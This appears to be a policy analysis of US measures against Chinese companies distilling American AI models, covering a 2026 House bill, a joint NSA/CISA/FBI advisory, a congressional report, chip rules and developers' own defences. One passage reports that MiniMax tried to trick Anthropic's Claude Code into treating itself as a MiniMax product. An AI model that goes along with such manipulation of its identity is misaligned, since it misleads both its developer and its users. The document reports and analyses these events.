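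The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), as Huizenga introduced it, defines the offence of a "model extraction attack" as taking a closed American model's capabilities without authorisation in order to build or improve another model. The querying must also get round the owner's access controls, use fraudulent or misrepresented credentials, or break terms that specifically forbid training on the model's outputs. Officials could infer the purpose from the volume, pattern or timing of the queries.

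Any one of the three is enough, so a developer who used a real name and paid the full price could still commit the offence by breaking the terms. The Center for Data Innovation (2026), a think tank that otherwise likes the bill, objects that this makes the definition too broad. A company can rewrite its terms at any time, so OpenAI could in effect change what counts as an attack on it.

The definition of "entities of concern" also extends beyond China. It covers Chinese and Russian companies because of their location, and any foreign person who carries out an extraction attack. A laboratory in Paris that trained a model on Claude's answers in violation of Anthropic's terms would qualify. Elon Musk's xAI has admitted to some distillation of OpenAI's models but would not qualify because it is American, a difference US diplomats might have to explain when asking France for help with this law.

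Once the bill became law, the Secretary of State would have 180 days to complete an assessment with the agencies that handle export controls. They would have to determine:

- who had carried out extraction attacks, and who had knowingly supplied the accounts;
- which countries the attacks came from, and where possible the location of the suppliers' offices and data centres;
- whether any agency of a government such as China's had given material help;
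- what the successful attacks had cost the United States in economic and security terms.

The assessment must also include a "diplomatic strategy to leverage United States allies and partners" in detecting and preventing attacks. This is the part of the bill most like the cable, and it would improve on the cable's published passages by letting embassies make specific requests. If the State Department knew that a reseller had an office in a particular city, for example, the embassy could ask the host government to act against that office. Just Security argues that the department should start on this strategy without waiting for Congress, and should also tell Beijing directly what consequences it would face if distillation continued.

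The State Department would publish an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List" on its website. The list would cover those who had conducted or directed attacks in the past year, so it would leave out the account suppliers and possibly DeepSeek's earliest campaigns. Just Security expects the assessment to reveal how much each Chinese laboratory depends on distillation, which is where the public evidence is weakest. The bill as introduced does not explicitly require this, so its inclusion would depend on how thorough officials chose to be.

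The bill's penalties are looser than its title suggests. Within 210 days of enactment, a committee of officials would vote on whether to put offenders on the Entity List. Read literally, the introduced text requires a vote only on attacks after the assessment is complete. If officials took the full 180 days allowed for the assessment, only attacks in the remaining month or so would require a vote, and a company that stopped before then could avoid one. The president could freeze property over earlier attacks too, but would not have to. Amendments made in committee may have changed some of this.

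H.R. 8283 had not become law by 15 November, when a student opinion article, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026), urged the federal government to pass it. Its best chance may be the annual defence authorisation bill, to which Just Security thought Congress might add it. The full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill by mid-October, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). Neither version has been confirmed to include H.R. 8283. In early December Congress was still considering whether to include tighter chip export controls in the defence bill, according to *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (The Washington Sun, 2026).

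Even if President Trump signed the bill on 31 December, the assessment would not be due until the end of June 2027, fourteen months after the cable.

Two other bills address issues that H.R. 8283 mostly does not. In July, two representatives and two senators, split evenly between the parties, introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act. It would let AI developers share more information about distillation and other threats, according to the Office of Rep. George Whitesides' *Reps. Whitesides and Latta, Sens. Schiff and Banks Introduce Bipartisan Bill*. This would address the antitrust worries that had limited what the companies shared with each other. The other bill, which was advancing in September, would promote American open-source models and, in a provision that resembles the cable's warning, publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star's *Congress advances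 new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026)).

### The September advisory

On 8 September the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published a joint advisory on distillation. The agencies accused six companies of extracting "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges" from American models since at least late 2024. The Associated Press noted that the advisory was more detailed than earlier US accusations.

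| Company | Period | What the agencies say it took |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Reasoning, legal work, writing and agent skills from 12 listed models, for R1 and V3 |
| Moonshot AI | Since at least mid-2025 | Software engineering and mathematics; GPT-4o data for Kimi K2 and Claude Fable 5 data for Kimi K3 |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Software engineering, customer-service dialogue and image creation, for Qwen |
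| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Reasoning and software engineering from Claude and Gemini, for M2 |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Coding and agent skills from Claude and GPT models, for Step 4 |
| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | Billions of tokens of GPT-5.5 data, as well as Claude data |

The advisory is far more specific than the known text of the cable, which contains no dates, quantities or names of American models. The agencies also marked the advisory for unrestricted sharing, so an embassy could give a copy to a sceptical technical official. By issuing it, the government began to keep two of the promises in the White House memo: to share information about distillers and to develop best practices against them.

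The published account of the six companies is still mostly a list of conclusions, without records that an outsider could check, and parts of it look careless. Of the twelve models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled for R1 and V3, at most three existed when R1 came out in January 2025. One of the twelve, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out at the end of September 2025, after the period in which the agencies say DeepSeek used it. DeepSeek released updated versions of R1 and V3 during 2025, which would explain most of the list, but the agencies don't distinguish these versions from the originals.

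The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released under a permissive licence. Learning from it would not be an extraction attack under H.R. 8283, which covers only closed models. The same list includes Google's image generator twice, once under its nickname. Chinese officials could have used these mistakes to challenge the accusation, though the mistakes don't show that it is false. They did not do so in their published replies.

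According to the agencies, MiniMax also used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write and check its own software, and tried to trick the tool into treating itself as a MiniMax product. Some of the 13 million MiniMax exchanges in Anthropic's February figures may therefore have been ordinary engineering work, although Anthropic's terms didn't allow that either.

#### Distillation as the "core"

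The agencies' boldest claim is that distillation campaigns form "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' AI development. They infer this from the campaigns' scale and sophistication. But scale alone cannot establish it, because a few billion tokens could be central to a model's fine-tuning but not to its development as a whole. The agencies do not compare any company's models trained with and without the American data.

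They have a stronger case when they call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. FDD had made a similar argument in February.

The agencies also judged that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". They say this in the summary and again when attributing the campaigns, but give no reason either time. Awareness is a modest charge, because officials could have learned of the accusations from the press since January 2025, and knowing about a company's conduct is different from ordering or paying for it. The assessment in H.R. 8283 would address the more useful question of whether any Chinese government agency gave material help.

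#### Advice for American companies, and no foreign signatures

The agencies advised American AI companies to watch for suspicious accounts and unusual patterns of use, share information with cloud platforms and other developers, and subtly change the answers they give suspected distillers to make those answers less useful for training. If a company wrongly suspected a genuine customer, that customer could end up paying for worse answers without knowing it.

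The State Department had warned about using distilled models. The agencies' advice is about stopping people from making them, so it does not help a foreign ministry decide whether to use DeepSeek. The summary mentions foreign governments only once, where the agencies say that the problem merits a coordinated response, including information-sharing with "allied nations". They do not say what an ally should share, or with whom.

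The advisory's only authors are NSA, CISA and the FBI, although foreign agencies often sign joint warnings about China. On 23 April, the day of the White House memo, agencies from several countries had issued a warning about Chinese botnets (networks of hijacked devices), so US partners were willing to accuse China in public that spring.

Allied signatures may have been missing in September because Washington did not ask for them, not because allies declined. The companies whose models the agencies listed as targets were all American, so a foreign agency that signed would have been vouching for evidence it had no way to collect. In a botnet case, by contrast, a British or Japanese agency may have victims and evidence of its own, because botnets can hijack devices in any country.

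### No Entity List penalties over distillation

The Commerce Department does not appear to have put any of the six companies on the Entity List over distillation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that listings were an option. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found no such listing by mid-October, and Hansen was still calling for one a month later.

One of the six is on the list for a different reason. The Commerce Department added Zhipu, the company behind Z.AI, in January 2025 because it judged that the company was helping to modernise China's military. According to the agencies, Z.AI had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by the middle of 2026. In September it had an open-weight model that the US government rated the most capable at hacking of any released so far, according to the House Homeland Security Committee. The listing may have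 made chips harder to get, but it did not stop the distillation or the company's progress.

A listing also does nothing about people who use the models, since somebody who downloads free weights from DeepSeek exports nothing to it.

The administration seems to have been looking for milder measures. In November Reuters reported that officials were considering whether to make American companies disclose their use of Chinese models. According to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*, officials wanted to discourage that use without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. This is better evidence of diplomatic restraint than the timing of the April memo, because it directly describes the motive behind the policy.

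### The House report of 20 November

The House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China opened a joint investigation on 29 April, five days after the cable. They were worried about the growing use of cheap Chinese models. Their announcement, *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026), named DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and MiniMax. The committees published their report on 20 November, hours after Trump returned from meeting Xi in Shenzhen.

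Most of what it adds concerns American users. Airbnb told the committees that it runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States to help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash, the food-delivery company, had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models, and thought replacing one of them could take six months. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer, so the committees pointed out that spending figures are a poor measure of how widely American firms use these models.

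Those findings put the State Department in an awkward position, because in April it had told diplomats to warn foreigners about models that well-known American companies were using every day, lawfully and for free. The committees conceded that running the models on American servers greatly reduces the risk of sending users' data to China. They also found that no American developer offered an open-weight alternative that matched the Chinese models on price, performance and flexibility. A ministry in Jakarta would also have trouble finding one.

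The committees made 12 recommendations. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, lists several of them, including:

- an American initiative to build open-weight models;
- an "AI bill of materials", meaning a record of the models inside a product;
- systematic testing of Chinese models;
- a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure.

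The chairmen also wanted American open-weight developers to have access to federal computing resources, and asked Trump to have agencies use their products.

The fifth and final group of recommendations, "Set Durable Rules and Work with Allies", takes up about one page of a 50-page report, while the group on sharing threat information and strengthening defences takes up about five. This is a little surprising, because the investigation had also looked at how companies around the world acquire Chinese models, according to the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). None of the recommendations that Smalley lists would need another government's help.

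The domestic recommendations might still do more for American diplomacy than the page on allies. In April the United States was asking others to be wary of models that it had not banned from its own contractors' work. If it adopted such a ban and published its test results, embassies could cite its example. A congressional report cannot impose either measure, and the administration had not adopted the contractor ban by early December.

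### The chip rule and the companies' own defences

The measure with the most direct effect abroad is a Commerce Department rule, unrelated to distillation, that took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence for Chinese companies' access to large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips in overseas data centres. Such data centres had let Chinese developers use Nvidia's processors without importing them. Trump was at a summit with Xi in Shenzhen the day the rule took effect, so the administration was evidently prepared to annoy Beijing over chips even then.

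The rule applies even to companies that have never prompted Claude. It is also much closer to the chip controls Uren had wanted than the April measures were.

The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters story, links to reports that Malaysia planned to put its data centres on alert over companies on American blacklists, and that data centres in Asia were approaching American customers to replace Chinese demand. The price of renting an Nvidia B300 chip had fallen 7% from the end of October, to $7.19 an hour. No government is known to have responded to the cable in a comparable way. A ministry loses nothing by ignoring a warning about DeepSeek, whereas breaking an American licensing rule may cut off a Johor data centre's supply of chips.

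American AI companies were meanwhile strengthening their own defences. In October Anthropic reported more industrial-scale attempts to distil Claude. According to Zhou, it responded by making the model's reasoning harder to extract and by separating its older and newer models more strictly. OpenAI made similar efforts. Both companies were already blocking distillers before the cable, without needing the State Department's help.

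### Delays at Z.AI and Moonshot AI

On 26 November Reuters reported that these defences had slowed Chinese AI development. Its main example was Z.AI, which had planned to release in November GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters. The company missed the date, according to two people familiar with the matter. One of them said increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were part of the reason.

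If that is right, it supports the American accusation more directly than most of what American officials have published, because better safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic could delay GLM-5.5 only if Z.AI was counting on their models' answers. The claim also came from people close to the Chinese industry.

But it rests on one anonymous person, who said "partly". GLM-5.5 is about four times the size of the 750-billion-parameter model on which Z.AI built its previous releases, and developers are often late when they scale up that much. Being on the Entity List probably also made it harder for Z.AI to get chips. Despite the delay, Z.AI still released another model, GLM-5.4, on 23 November. Z.AI says a new design lets it match models of two to three trillion parameters.

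The chip rule explains little of the missed November date because it took effect only on the 19th, though suppliers may have started to pull back earlier. Z.AI had hoped to finish training and release GLM-5.5 by the end of the year, but the same person said the rule could push this into the first quarter of 2027 or later. The safeguards therefore explain part of a delay of perhaps a month or two, and the rule would explain most of any further delay.

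Moonshot expects the usual six months between its major releases to become a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, but it has not reported a delay. Its forecast is about chips and does not mention safeguards. Moonshot may also keep some overseas access, since a licensing rule can allow it. The company released Kimi K3 on 16 July, so on its usual schedule its next major model would not be due until mid-January 2027.
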